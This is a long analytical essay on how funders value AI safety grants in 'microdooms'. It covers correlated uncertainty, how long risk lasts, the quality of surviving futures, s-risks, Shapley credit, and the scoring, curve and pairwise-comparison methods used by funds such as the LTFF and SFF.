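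If every pair of the four factors has a correlation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, the 90% range widens from 0.01–100 microdooms to about 0.0007–1,450. The grant's mean effect rises to 18,000 microdooms, or 180 basis points, while its median effect stays at one microdoom. Few people would believe that a single grant has such a large mean effect, so a result like this is a reason to recheck the upper ends of the inputs.

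Correlation between inputs can also narrow an estimate's range. In NunoSempere's benchmark, someone who counts more people as part of the AI safety community should usually credit the community with more risk reduction. If those two inputs have a correlation of 0.5, the spread in the cost per basis point falls from a factor of 640 to about 120.

Choosing the highest of many uncertain estimates inflates the result further. If 20 equally good projects each get an independent estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way, the highest estimate will typically be more than 100 times too high.

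## Does a microdoom mean the same thing to everyone?

Two funders can agree on every input and every average and still disagree about how much a grant is worth, because they may value a microdoom differently. But they can rank grants in the same order. If every microdoom is worth the same amount, *V*, a grant that averts twice as many is twice as good whatever *V* is.

Jurkovic gave this defense of the unit in reply to a reader of the 2023 career estimate. The reader had assumed that 10^36 people could one day live in the Milky Way, which makes a microdoom worth 10^30 lives. From this, the reader calculated that a typical safety researcher might save 10^22 lives with each second of work.

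At the other extreme, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) cites a projection that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. A microdoom would then be worth at most 30,000 future lives.

People with views this far apart will agree on which of two grants is better only if each person values all microdooms equally and everyone counts them the same way. There are reasons to doubt both conditions.

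### How long does the danger last?

Another reader told Jurkovic that a microdoom is a fall in total risk, whereas safety work often lowers the risk only for a while. Suppose the total risk is 10%, the danger stays constant while it lasts, and a grant cuts that danger by 0.1% of its level for the next five years. The grant averts about 95 microdooms if the danger lasts five years, but about one if it lasts 500. Two donors who agree about the total risk and the grant's effect over the next five years could still differ a hundredfold in their estimates of microdooms averted, because they disagree about how long the danger will last.

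Thorstad's version of this objection starts from the difference between the risk in one period, *r*, and the cumulative risk over *N* periods:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − r)^N

Thorstad applies it to Bostrom's claim that averting 0.01 microdoom is worth 100 million lives. Bostrom's figure assumes that people could live on Earth for another billion years, or ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance (0.01 microdoom) of lasting that long, the risk has to be below about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6). That is about 90,000 times lower than Ord's one in six. If the risk stays anywhere near one in six, no grant made today can raise the chance of surviving a billion years by even 0.01 microdoom.

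Much smaller risks also compound. In an example from *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a risk of 1 in 100,000 every thousand years leaves a 0.0045% chance of surviving a billion years.

A simpler case has just two periods, this century and everything after it. Suppose a grant lowers this century's risk from 20% to 19.99%, a reduction of 100 microdooms. How much this lowers the risk over all time depends on the risk after this century.

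| Risk in the later period | Survives both periods without the grant | Survives both with the grant | Microdooms averted over all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78.4% | 78.4098% | 98 |
| 60% | 32% | 32.004% | 40 |
| 99% | 0.8% | 0.8001% | 1 |

If a funder asks how many microdooms a grant averts without specifying a time period, people who agree about everything the grant does could give any answer from 1 to 100.

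The value of a reduction can change even more. Thorstad reworked a 2017 cost estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would cut biological risk by 1%. The original's most favourable figure was about $0.13 per year of life saved, assuming that the reduction lasts a million years and that nothing else threatens humanity. If the reduction lasts one century and the total risk is 20% per century, each year of life saved costs $250, about 2,000 times as much.

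The best reply is that AI risk probably isn't constant. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, distinguishes dangers that accumulate for as long as we face them, such as asteroids and nuclear war, from "transition risks". Superintelligent AI may kill everyone when it arrives, but if humanity gets through the transition, that danger may be over. The time of perils hypothesis is the idea that risk is high now and will soon fall to a permanently low level. In *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, Mathers (2025) asked forum readers for an answer to Thorstad, and one reply pointed to discussions of this hypothesis.

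According to the critique, a constant discount rate is right only for someone who is sure of a constant risk. In the two-period example, a donor who gives a 30% chance to the 2% row and a 70% chance to the 99% row should expect the grant to avert about 30 microdooms over all time. A donor who gives 90% to the 2% row should expect 88. This threefold difference is small compared with most of the other disagreements in these estimates.

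If two grants both lower this century's risk, whatever happens later scales their effects equally, so their ranking stays the same. This stops being true when one grant's effect outlasts the other's. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a Rethink Priorities report by Muñoz Morán, contrasts a law limiting AI computing power, which the next government may repeal after five years, with a space shield that could protect Earth from asteroids for thousands of years. In one of the report's examples, the risk is 0.2229% a year for a century and 0.01% a year after that. Halving the annual risk for five years lowers the century's total by about 45 basis points, and halving it for 50 years lowers it by about 459. Over 10,000 years, the five-year halving lowers total risk by only about 17 basis points. Applicants who promise to halve a risk should therefore state how long the reduction would last.

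### Survival in a poor future

The value of a microdoom also depends on how good the future is if humanity survives. One reader of Zhang's 2021 question about the price of a basis point wanted the unit to mean 1/10,000 of the difference between a catastrophe and a near-best future. Replacing extinction with a future half as good as the best would then count half as much as replacing it with the best. This reader expected the future to be either close to worthless or close to the best possible, in which case measuring by value and measuring by survival would nearly agree. Another reader thought the future could be wonderful by our standards and last for ages, yet achieve less than 1% of what was possible.

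If the second reader is right, any threshold for "catastrophe" produces odd results. Under Zhang's definition, which sets the threshold at 50% of the future's potential, a project that replaces an outcome worth 45% with one worth 55% averts a catastrophe. A project that replaces extinction with an outcome worth 45% doesn't, although it adds four and a half times as much value.

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, splits the value of the future into two factors:

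value of the future = Surviving × Flourishing

Surviving is the chance of avoiding a future of almost no value. Flourishing is how good the future will be if we do avoid it, as a share of the best feasible future. If Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, the future is worth 8% of the best feasible future. Removing all the risk would raise that to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the entire 20% risk (200,000 microdooms).

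The same beliefs can give a different total risk under Zhang's definition than under MacAskill's. In *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill defines an existential catastrophe as a near-total loss of value this century. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* adds that this includes a takeover by a valueless superintelligence that leaves humans alive. The example has 2,000 basis points of risk under this definition. If every surviving future is worth only 10% of the best, the risk under Zhang's definition is 10,000 basis points, because all of those futures fall below the 50% line.

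A funder can still compare two projects against AI takeover if Flourishing is the same for both, but it may differ. MacAskill argues that a world that needs saving is more likely to be badly coordinated or poorly governed, so its future, if saved, will probably be worse than average. Suppose one grant helps only if developers already cooperate, and the future is then worth 20% of the best future. Another grant prevents takeover at the last minute in a reckless race, and the future is then worth 5%. If each averts one microdoom, the first does four times as much good.

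MacAskill concedes that improving the future may be harder than preventing a catastrophe, and considers this the strongest argument against focusing on Flourishing. The same argument is a good practical defence of the microdoom, because if nobody knows how to raise Flourishing, a unit that ignores it leaves out few real options. But this defence doesn't help with the two grants in the last paragraph, because they differ in which futures they save.

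### Would survivors just die a little later?

In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, Vasco Grilo (2024) argues that preventing extinction may hardly change the chance of an enormously valuable future. Preventing extinction makes near-worthless futures less likely, but Grilo expects most of that probability to shift to futures that are only slightly better, such as one where the last human dies in 2050 instead of 2049. He compares this to a pen that goes missing from his desk while he is away for ten minutes. The pen is probably still nearby, even though light could have travelled 180 million km in that time.

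Grilo illustrates the claim by supposing that a project's effect on the probability of a future shrinks exponentially as the value *v* of that future grows. Futures of value *v* then contribute to the project's benefit in proportion to v × e^(−v), which is effectively zero at Grilo's average for the size of the future, 1.4 × 10^52 lives.

The result depends entirely on measuring *v* in single lives. If *v* were measured in units of 10^52 lives instead, the exponential factor would be e^(−1.4), or about 25%. Grilo offers the formula only as an illustration and gives no particular reason for using one life as the unit.

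Cotton-Barratt replied with a simpler case, in which a new danger has a 1% chance of ending the universe immediately and otherwise changes nothing. The danger lowers the expected value of the future by 1%, so removing it must raise that value by 1%, however large the future is. He also pointed out that birth takes up about 0.0001% of a life, yet medical care during birth can add far more than that to life expectancy.

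Grilo accepted the arithmetic but thought that risks are harder to reduce when more value depends on them, which would make such a danger practically impossible to remove. Cotton-Barratt allowed that this may hold as a rough pattern across causes, but said that raising the stakes doesn't make a danger harder to avert if nothing else changes. Another reader, Dan Keys, suggested imagining many civilisations like ours. Some that die out will differ only by bad luck from some that have a near miss and then flourish for ages.

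These replies seem right about dangers that people either survive or don't. In an example from the same discussion, a healthy 22-year-old who survives crossing dangerous seas on a raft will probably live for decades afterward. But Grilo's argument reveals a weakness in counting catastrophes up to a deadline. If the deadline is 2100, a project that delays extinction from 2099 to 2101 gets full credit for averting it.

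Grilo also disagrees with most users of the unit about which events count as existential catastrophes. He puts the chance that a repeat of the mass extinction 66 million years ago would be one at 0.0513%, because something similarly intelligent would probably evolve again. Lowering the chance of such an event by 1 in 1,000,000 therefore averts about 0.0005 microdooms by his count, while someone who treats every human extinction as an existential catastrophe would count one microdoom.

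### Lasting changes and extreme suffering

Some projects could improve the long-run future without making a catastrophe less likely. MacAskill's examples include giving advanced AI good values as well as making it controllable, and deciding how people will govern space. Such work averts no microdooms unless it prevents an outcome bad enough to count as a catastrophe.

The count can also miss disasters that permanently reduce the population without causing extinction. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, question the common assumption that the population recovers from anything short of extinction. It recovers in Malthus's model, where natural resources limit the number of people. But suppose economic conditions determine how many children people want, and a war destroys equal shares of the population and of everything people use to produce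 goods. Each survivor then has as much to work with as before and no economic reason to have a larger family, so the population stays smaller.

Suppose a project makes a permanent 20% fall in population one percentage point less likely, and the value of the future is proportional to the number of people in it. The project raises the expected value of the future by 0.2%, as much as averting 2,000 microdooms of extinction. A funder who counts only losses of more than half the future's value would credit the project with no benefit. Alexandrie and Eden advise considerable caution about their estimates, since the forces that determine family size would have to stay stable for a very long time.

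A worse problem is that averting microdooms could increase "s-risks", the risks of futures with astronomical amounts of suffering. MichaelStJules (2021) points out in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?* that an AI which kills everyone and has no interest in conscious beings might cause no further suffering. If safety work prevents that outcome, humanity or its AI systems may go on to create vast numbers of beings who can suffer.

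Suppose a project lowers extinction risk by 1,000 microdooms, moving 990 of them to good futures and 10 to futures of extreme suffering. The suffering futures also count as existential catastrophes, so the project averts a net 990 microdooms. If a donor values a good future at 1, extinction at 0 and extreme suffering at −100, the gain is 990 and the loss is 1,000. That donor should reject the project, even though it looks excellent when measured in microdooms.

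A forum member called steve2152, who disclosed a conflict of interest, replied by comparing AI development to throwing darts. The bullseye is an AI that does what people want. Other parts of the board have large negative scores, because an AI with almost the right goals might create suffering. Missing the board scores zero, so improving developers' aim could do harm if they would otherwise miss. But steve2152 expects them to hit the board anyway, because everyone who builds an AI tries to make it do something they want, and in that case better aim helps. MichaelStJules wasn't convinced that moving closer to the bullseye reduces the danger, since an AI with more human-like goals may also take more interest in creating sentient beings.

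The dartboard is a reasonable argument about the direction of the effect, but it doesn't show how bad suffering is compared with extinction. Greaves notes that whether extinction is enormously bad depends on disputed ethics. Some people give far more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. Others doubt that people who never come to exist lose anything. People in either group may still think a permanent dictatorship would be terrible. They would then value a microdoom of dictatorship far more than a microdoom of extinction, so no single *V* describes their views.

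### Why the effects of grants don't add up

Even people who agree on what a microdoom is can get the wrong total by adding up the separate effects of grants. If two grants would each halve a 10% risk, either one alone lowers it to 5%, a fall of 5 percentage points. Together they lower it to 2.5%, a fall of 7.5 points instead of 10, because the second grant halves only the 5% that remains after the first.

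The overlap between small grants is negligible. If two grants each avert one microdoom of a 10% risk, their combined effect is only about 0.00001 microdooms less than two. But adding up the estimates for a large portfolio can badly overstate its effect. Suppose 1,000 grants each cut the remaining part of the same 10% risk by 0.1%. Assessed alone, each averts 100 microdooms, which adds up to the whole 10%, but together they leave a risk of 3.7%. Zhang's worry about saving several Earths on paper is partly about this kind of sum.

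Grants can also depend on each other, as the salary and the computing time for a single paper do. If a tool that detects deception and a team trained to run it lower the risk by 5 points together but achieve nothing apart, each funder can claim all 5 points, for a total of 10. If two funders instead pay for tools that do the same job, neither can claim any reduction, because either could withdraw without changing the risk.

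The table shows all three cases, in percentage points of risk. The last column divides the total using the Shapley value.

| Two grants that | Together avert | Sum if each assumes the other is absent | Sum if each assumes the other is present | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each halve a 10% risk | 7.5 | 10 | 5 | 3.75 |
| work only together | 5 | 0 | 10 | 2.5 |
| do the same job | 5 | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |

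#### Dividing the credit

With *n* contributors, *v* for the risk that a group averts and *P* for everyone who joined before contributor *i*, the Shapley value is

credit of i = average over all n! orders of [v(P with i) − v(P)]

When two grants each halve a risk that starts at 10%, the first averts 5 percentage points and the second averts 2.5. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each grant credit for 3.75 points. With this method, the credits always add up to the total reduction, equal contributors get equal credit, and a contributor who never makes a difference gets none.

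*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) shows how counting only counterfactual effects can lead donors to choose worse projects. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they could fund one $2,000 project that does 15 units of good, or each could fund a separate $1,000 project that does 10. Each would claim all 15 units for the joint project, because it fails without either of them, so both prefer it to claiming 10. Together they then do 15 units of good instead of 20. The Shapley value gives each of them credit for only 7.5 units from the joint project, so both would prefer the separate projects.

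The Shapley value can also divide credit for a career. Suppose a job averts 100 microdooms and three equally good people apply. Without the organisation, none would be averted, but losing any one applicant would change nothing. The Shapley value credits the organisation with 75 microdooms and each applicant with about 8.3.

Sempere's conclusion that donors should maximise their Shapley value seems wrong for a funder deciding on the next grant. If somebody else has already committed to pay for a tool, a second grant for the same tool averts nothing, but its Shapley value is still half of the tool's effect. The rule is more useful when several funders want to report what they achieved together without their claims adding up to more than the total.

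The answer also depends on who counts as one contributor. In Sempere's example of a vaccination campaign, a charity that sends reminders gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one contributor, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all essential.

A funder who switches from counterfactual effect to Shapley values also needs a new funding bar. Suppose a grant costs $50 million per basis point of risk reduction by its counterfactual effect, and three other contributors are equally essential to the result. By Shapley value, the grant gets a quarter of the credit, so it costs $200 million per basis point. It would meet a bar of $100 million per basis point by the first measure but not by the second.

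### Which comparisons survive?

Suppose an analyst assesses two interpretability grants of the same size, using the same definition of existential risk and the same deadline for both, and finds that they avert 0.2 and 0.1 microdooms. If half of the worlds saved this century would be lost later, both numbers halve. If the surviving future is worth only a tenth of the best possible one, both are also divided by ten. The first grant is still twice as good as the second, because each adjustment changes both numbers by the same factor.

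The ranking is much less reliable if the two numbers come from different analysts. One may have counted only extinction before 2100, while the other counted every outcome in which humanity achieves less than half its potential, over all time. The ranking is also less reliable if one analyst compares an interpretability grant with an asteroid shield, whose effect lasts far longer, or with a campaign against dictatorship, which saves a different kind of future.

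A funder can make some of these estimates easier to compare by asking which definition, period and other grants each one assumes. Even then, donors who agree on the number of microdooms can have good reason to fund different projects if they disagree about how bad extinction is compared with extreme suffering.

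## What can a grantmaker use in place of the conversion?

Most funders of AI safety research choose between applications without estimating microdooms. They score applications, weigh them against written criteria, or draw curves of how useful each extra dollar would be. Each of these methods can produce a ranking, which is often all a funder with a fixed budget needs. But funders who rank a paper above a place on a training program have still compared the two, usually without writing down how they made the comparison.

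### Scores and votes

The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, worth just under $35 million in total according to EA Funds, which ran it. The average grant was about $43,000. The fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* explains how it chose them. One manager assessed an application's benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average score passed a threshold, which varied between 2.0 and 2.5 before rising to 2.9 in 2023. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes the same system with a threshold of 2.5 to 3.

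A score of zero was supposed to mean that a grant was no better than burning the money, but one manager gave low positive scores to grants that seemed slightly harmful, so that more confident colleagues could outvote that manager. A score of 1 could therefore mean "slightly useful" from one manager and "probably slightly harmful" from another.

A score of 4 also needn't mean twice the value of a score of 2. Suppose three managers give a software tool 5, 1 and 1, and give a paper 3, 3 and 3. The average scores are 2.3 and 3.0, so only the paper passes a threshold of 2.9. But if each extra point means three times as much value, the tool's scores represent values of 243, 3 and 3, and the paper's represent 27 each. The tool's average value is then 83, about three times the paper's.

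This matters most if a few grants do nearly all the good. EA Funds expects that of its new Transformative AI Fund, where an occasional great success has to make up for many grants that achieve little. Averaging scores can screen out a project that one manager has correctly identified as exceptional, but it also screens out projects that one manager has badly overrated, and a funder can't tell the two apart from the scores.

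The managers seldom did the arithmetic behind a score. In a discussion of the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023 grant recommendations*, one of them guessed that they made explicit rough calculations for 5–20% of grants. The fund is now closing, and *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) says most of its remaining money will go out through a platform that uses curves instead of scores.

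### Curves of marginal value

The method comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which used it in 2025 to recommend $34 million of grants for the technology investor Jaan Tallinn to make. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve evaluators, called "recommenders", drew curves showing how valuable each further dollar to an applicant would be. Tallinn drew similar curves for the recommenders, based on how far he wanted to defer to each. The fund explains that an algorithm then has the recommenders take turns allocating money according to their curves. After seeing the result, the recommenders discuss their differences and revise the curves.

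Suppose a recommender has $150,000 to allocate between a tool and a fellowship. The first dollar for the tool is worth 10 units, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000. The first dollar for the fellowship is worth 6 units, and the value falls in a straight line to zero at $120,000. The recommender gives the first $80,000 to the tool, at which point its next dollar is also worth 6 units, and then splits the remaining $70,000 equally. The tool ends up with $115,000 and the fellowship with $35,000.

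Multiplying both curves by a thousand would leave these grants unchanged, so the recommender doesn't need to estimate how many microdooms a dollar averts. The recommender still has to claim that the tool's first dollar is worth 1.67 times the fellowship's, and the curves don't include the reasons for that ratio.

Under this system, one enthusiastic recommender can get a project funded without a majority. In 2025 the fund divided its recommenders into tracks, two of which recommended similar totals of $15 million and $14 million. The "Freedom" track recommended $1,561,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the "Main" track $46,000. For Lightcone Infrastructure, the Main track recommended $1,245,000 and the Freedom track $26,000. These gaps probably exaggerate the disagreement, because once one track has covered most of what an organisation needs, all the recommenders value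 further funding for it less.

*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) opened the same method to other funders. Its first round should distribute about $20 million, with recommendations due around 23 October 2026. Funders who want to fund the same project split its cost in proportion to their budgets. If a funder with $10 million wants to give a project up to $100,000, and a funder with $5 million wants to give it up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 two to one, and the smaller funder pays the remaining $50,000.

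The curves can't be better than the thought that goes into them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, reports that recommenders in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest round had a nominal 30 hours to consider more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes each, though he has often spent much longer. He also found that a single marginal value had to reflect many conflicting considerations. Another recommender, in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), guesses that the grants achieve over half of what a better system could with the same budget. This guess is itself a relative valuation, and it is given without a unit or a calculation.

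### Written criteria and points

Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made over $150 million of grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which advertises a fellowship with the team. MATS says fellows may write up the importance, neglectedness and tractability of projects the team might set up. Someone still has to decide how much tractability makes up for a lack of importance, as with Hendrycks and Mazeika's dots.

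The foundation's published considerations for AI governance include an applicant's theory of change (how the work is supposed to achieve its goal), track record, strategic judgment, awareness of risks and value for money. Staff weigh these holistically. Their rejection letter to one advocacy group mentioned doubts about its political aptitude and lobbying record but gave no scores or benchmark.

A rubric would state how much each criterion counts. Some American competitions for homelessness funding, for example, give up to 8 points for providing as many flats as promised and up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance. Applicants know what they have to do, and an assessor who wants to favour a friend has to misreport something specific. The usual worry is that applicants will do things only to earn points. An advocacy group that earns points for meetings with officials can arrange many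 useless meetings, so the funder may have to score their quality too.

Rubrics have a more basic problem when they are used for research. A rubric adds the scores for separate factors, but the value of research depends mostly on the product of those factors. For example, a funder might give up to 10 points each for the applicant's ability and the topic's relevance, then add the two scores.

| Applicant | Ability | Relevance | Points added | Points multiplied |
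|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant, irrelevant topic | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Brilliant, marginal topic | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 |
| Good, relevant topic | 6 | 6 | 12 | 36 |

Adding the scores gives the last two the same total and the first nearly as much. Multiplying them corrects the order, but a product of 36 represents 1.8 times the value of a product of 20 only if the points are proportional to ability and relevance. Setting a minimum score for each criterion is a cruder fix, but it doesn't require that assumption.

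### How many times better is one grant than another?

In relative valuation, a grantmaker directly estimates the ratio of one item's value to another's. Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, points out that "how much better is A than B?" is more concrete than "what is A worth?". *A peek at pairwise preference estimation in economics* traces such comparative questions back to Thurstone in 1927, and warns that people find it harder to say how much better an item is than to say which is better.

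Suppose a funder is comparing a paper, a tool and a training place.

1. *Choose a reference.* The paper is worth 1.
2. *Ask about each pair.* The evaluator says the tool is worth 4 papers, the training place is worth 5 tools, and the training place is worth 10 papers.
3. *Check consistency.* If the tool is worth 4 papers and the place is worth 5 tools, the place should be worth 20 papers. At least one answer is wrong.
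4. *Fit a scale.* Write *t* for the value of the tool and *p* for the value of the place, and choose them to minimise

(ln t − ln 4)² + (ln p − ln t − ln 5)² + (ln p − ln 10)²

Using logarithms makes an answer that is double what it should be count the same as one that is half what it should be. The best fit is *t* = 3.2 and *p* = 12.6, which changes each of the three answers by a factor of 1.26.

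5. *Divide by cost.* If the paper costs $50,000, the tool $150,000 and the place $100,000, then $100,000 buys 2 units of value as papers, 2.1 as a tool and 12.6 as a training place.

The training place is the best choice whichever answer was wrong. The choice between the tool and more papers is too close for the fitted scale to settle. If the first answer was wrong, the tool is worth only 2 papers, and funding more papers is better. The tool is the better choice if either of the other answers was wrong, because it is then worth 4 papers. The funder should therefore ask the evaluator to resolve the contradiction before relying on the average.

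#### What happened when researchers tried it

Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, tested this on six researchers from the effective altruism community. They compared 15 pieces of research, ranging from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Each researcher spent one or two hours with an app that showed two items at a time and asked how many times as valuable one was as the other. Sempere also wrote the SoGive study of thresholds, under the name NunoSempere.

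The app prevented anyone from preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, but the ratios they gave could still contradict each other. One researcher, Misha Yagudin, compared successive items in a chain and gave ratios of 2, 100 and 2, which implies that the last item was worth 400 times the first. When asked to compare those two items directly, Yagudin gave a ratio of 33. Gavin Leech took particular care to be consistent, but two of his items differed by a factor of 10 when compared one way and 50,000 when compared another way.

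Sempere dealt with such conflicts by taking the geometric mean of the values from every route that leads steadily up or down to the reference item. Routes that give 60, 20 and 25 would combine to 31. In the training place example, this method gives 14.1 papers instead of 12.6 and leaves the tool at 4.

The researchers ranked the items in fairly similar orders but disagreed widely about how much more valuable one item was than another. Fin Moorhouse judged the most valuable item to be worth about 130,000 times the least valuable, while Leech put the ratio at about 4 trillion. Some of this disagreement came from unclear instructions, since some participants weren't sure what kind of value the questions referred to. Still, a funder who asked these people which of two papers to support would often have got the same answer from all of them, but couldn't have worked out from their estimates how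 much more to pay for that paper.

In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), Sempere tried again with actual AI safety grants. Six researchers valued nine grants after the fact, counting only the good that would not have happened without the money. They gave ranges instead of single numbers, first in the app and then in a tree. In the tree, they compared each grant with a reference grant for its category, then compared the reference grants with a year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Each researcher spent two to three hours on the whole process.

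Sempere was very surprised by how often one person's two ranges for the same grant didn't overlap. For a grant to Oxford for research on the global politics of AI, this happened with two of the five people who used both methods. One researcher nevertheless thought this grant accounted for 71% of the value of all nine grants.

The group then talked for an hour and estimated again by dividing about 100 points among the grants. This time the ranges mostly agreed. For the Oxford grant they were 48 to 90, −16 to 54, 41 to 124, 23 to 233, 20 to 180 and 0.1 to 1,000. The last range is so wide that it would overlap with almost any other, and the estimates weren't independent after the discussion. Sempere counts the agreement as a weak sign of accuracy and suggests checking it against a separate group.

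The tree also shows that a single absolute estimate is enough to convert a relative scale into an absolute one. One participant estimated that a year of Christiano's work reduces existential risk by 0.03%. If that means percentage points, the year averts 300 microdooms, and multiplying that person's relative values by 300 converts them all to microdooms. Under the logarithmic model with 1,100 people and ten-year careers, an average researcher averts 1.6 microdooms a year. A funder who only wants to rank the nine grants doesn't need to choose between these figures.

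#### Comparing with a grant at the bar

A simpler version needs only one comparison per application. The funder picks a past grant that was barely worth funding and asks whether the new one is better per dollar. The Long-Term Future Fund has published lightly fictionalised lists of grants it narrowly accepted or rejected, such as a six-month stipend for an independent safety researcher. Other funders could use these as benchmarks.

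This works well for another stipend but less well for a lobbying campaign, where the evaluator has to compare two very different things. Such comparisons can go badly. In *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, respondents were indifferent, on average, between improving American AI policy by 5%, giving a good grantmaker another $8.1 million, producing 32.5 good explanatory videos and gaining 13 technical AI academics. That makes one academic worth two and a half videos. A commenter found these rates extremely implausible and thought the respondents were massively underrating the US government. The benchmark also goes out of date when the threshold rises, since a stipend that just passed at 2.0 would fail at 2.9.

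A grantmaker choosing between two training courses can use an intermediate unit, such as quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), without converting it to a reduction in existential risk. This works poorly for choosing between a course and testing software, because the software's main benefit may be the failures it catches, which QARYs don't measure.

### Should funders trust explicit estimates or judgment?

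Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, made the best-known case against relying on explicit estimates in his 2011 essay *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)*. A funder who picks the project with the highest estimate gives a wild guess as much weight as a careful study, so poorly understood projects tend to rank highest. Karnofsky proposes treating the estimate as evidence and combining it with a prior, meaning what the funder would have expected of such a project before seeing the estimate. A less reliable estimate should change that expectation less.

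With lognormal uncertainty, the combined best guess is

adjusted effect = prior^(1 − w) × estimate^w, where w = s² / (s² + e²)

Here *s* is the spread of the prior and *e* is the likely error in the estimate, both on a logarithmic scale. Suppose grants of a certain size typically avert 0.05 microdooms, give or take a factor of ten. One applicant claims 5 microdooms, from a model that could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way. The weight *w* is then 0.2, and the adjusted figure is 0.13 microdooms. A second applicant claims only 1 microdoom, but the error is at most about a factor of ten. The weight is then 0.5 and the adjusted figure is 0.22 microdooms, so the second grant ranks higher despite its smaller claim.

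This seems right, and it supports adjusting explicit estimates more than abandoning them. The adjustment needs a prior for how many microdooms a grant averts, and nobody has a record of what past grants averted. Karnofsky thought that people often use common sense to make a similar correction informally, when they distrust a spectacular claim with little evidence behind it. A funder who relies on common sense can't check whether the correction was too large.

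Defenders of explicit estimates reply that funders who rely on judgment make the same conversion implicitly. Suppose a funder's bar is $1 million per microdoom, and the funder would pay $300,000 for a tool but not $400,000. The funder is acting as if the tool averts between 0.3 and 0.4 microdooms. But if a funder has no such bar, choosing a tool over a course implies only that the funder considers the tool better value, which is consistent with the tool averting any number of microdooms.

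Writing the steps down makes mistakes easier to find, as Sempere's own example shows. To value the Centre for the Governance of AI, Sempere multiplied a 12% chance of human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that it would then be built in Britain, a 90% chance that DeepMind would be the builder, and a 5-point rise, from 50% to 55%, in the chance of a good outcome. The product is 16.2 basis points. The post gives 8.1, probably because Sempere also multiplied by the initial 50%. Sempere then replaced the figures with ranges and reported 52 basis points, but the ranges give only about 5.

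Anyone with a calculator can find these errors, whereas an error of the same size behind a score of +3 would stay hidden. The errors did not change the conclusion, however, because the centre looked like an outstanding grant by either method and would still look like one at 5 basis points. Explicit estimates would be most useful when two grants are close, but that is also when an error of this size can reverse their order.

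Sempere recommends quick relative estimates for small decisions and explicit models of the path to impact for important ones. Even the quick method took 20 to 40 hours in the experiment with nine grants, or roughly three to five hours per grant, which supports this recommendation.

### One pair of grants, valued both ways

An evaluator could compare the $150,000 deception tool with the $50,000 of undergraduate stipends, which yield 17 QARYs in the CAIS models. If the evaluator thinks the tool is six times as valuable as the stipends, then it is twice as valuable per dollar, because it costs three times as much.

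The tool averts an estimated 0.14 microdooms after subtracting the harm it might do. The estimate for the stipends depends on how many microdooms a QARY averts, which is 0.019 in Jurkovic's logarithmic model and 0.00035 in the Pennsylvania student's calculator.

| Method | Tool | Stipends | Better buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative value per dollar | 2 | 1 | Tool |
| Microdooms per $1M, Jurkovic's model | 0.9 | 6.5 | Stipends |
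| Microdooms per $1M, calculator | 0.9 | 0.12 | Tool |

The ranking changes if a QARY averts more than 0.0027 microdooms. An evaluator who accepts the 0.14 for the tool and still calls it twice as good per dollar is assuming that a QARY averts about 0.0014 microdooms, which is one-fourteenth of Jurkovic's figure and four times the calculator's. The evaluator can then judge whether their own assumption is plausible, even if they had never considered it.

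The evaluator may also have forgotten that the tool could backfire. Omitting that harm raises the tool's estimate to 0.96 microdooms averted, or 6.4 per $1 million, which practically ties it with the stipends even in Jurkovic's model. The stipends' figure also omits harm, although some of the students may go on to make AI more powerful. If the tool's harm is counted, the students' harm would have to cancel about 86% of the stipends' benefit in Jurkovic's model before the tool became the better buy.

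In the CAIS models, the stipends produce 340 QARYs per $1 million and the student group at a top university produces 140, so the stipends rank higher whatever value a funder puts on a QARY. An evaluator who prefers the student group must disagree with how the models count research years, and the funder can ask which weight they would change.
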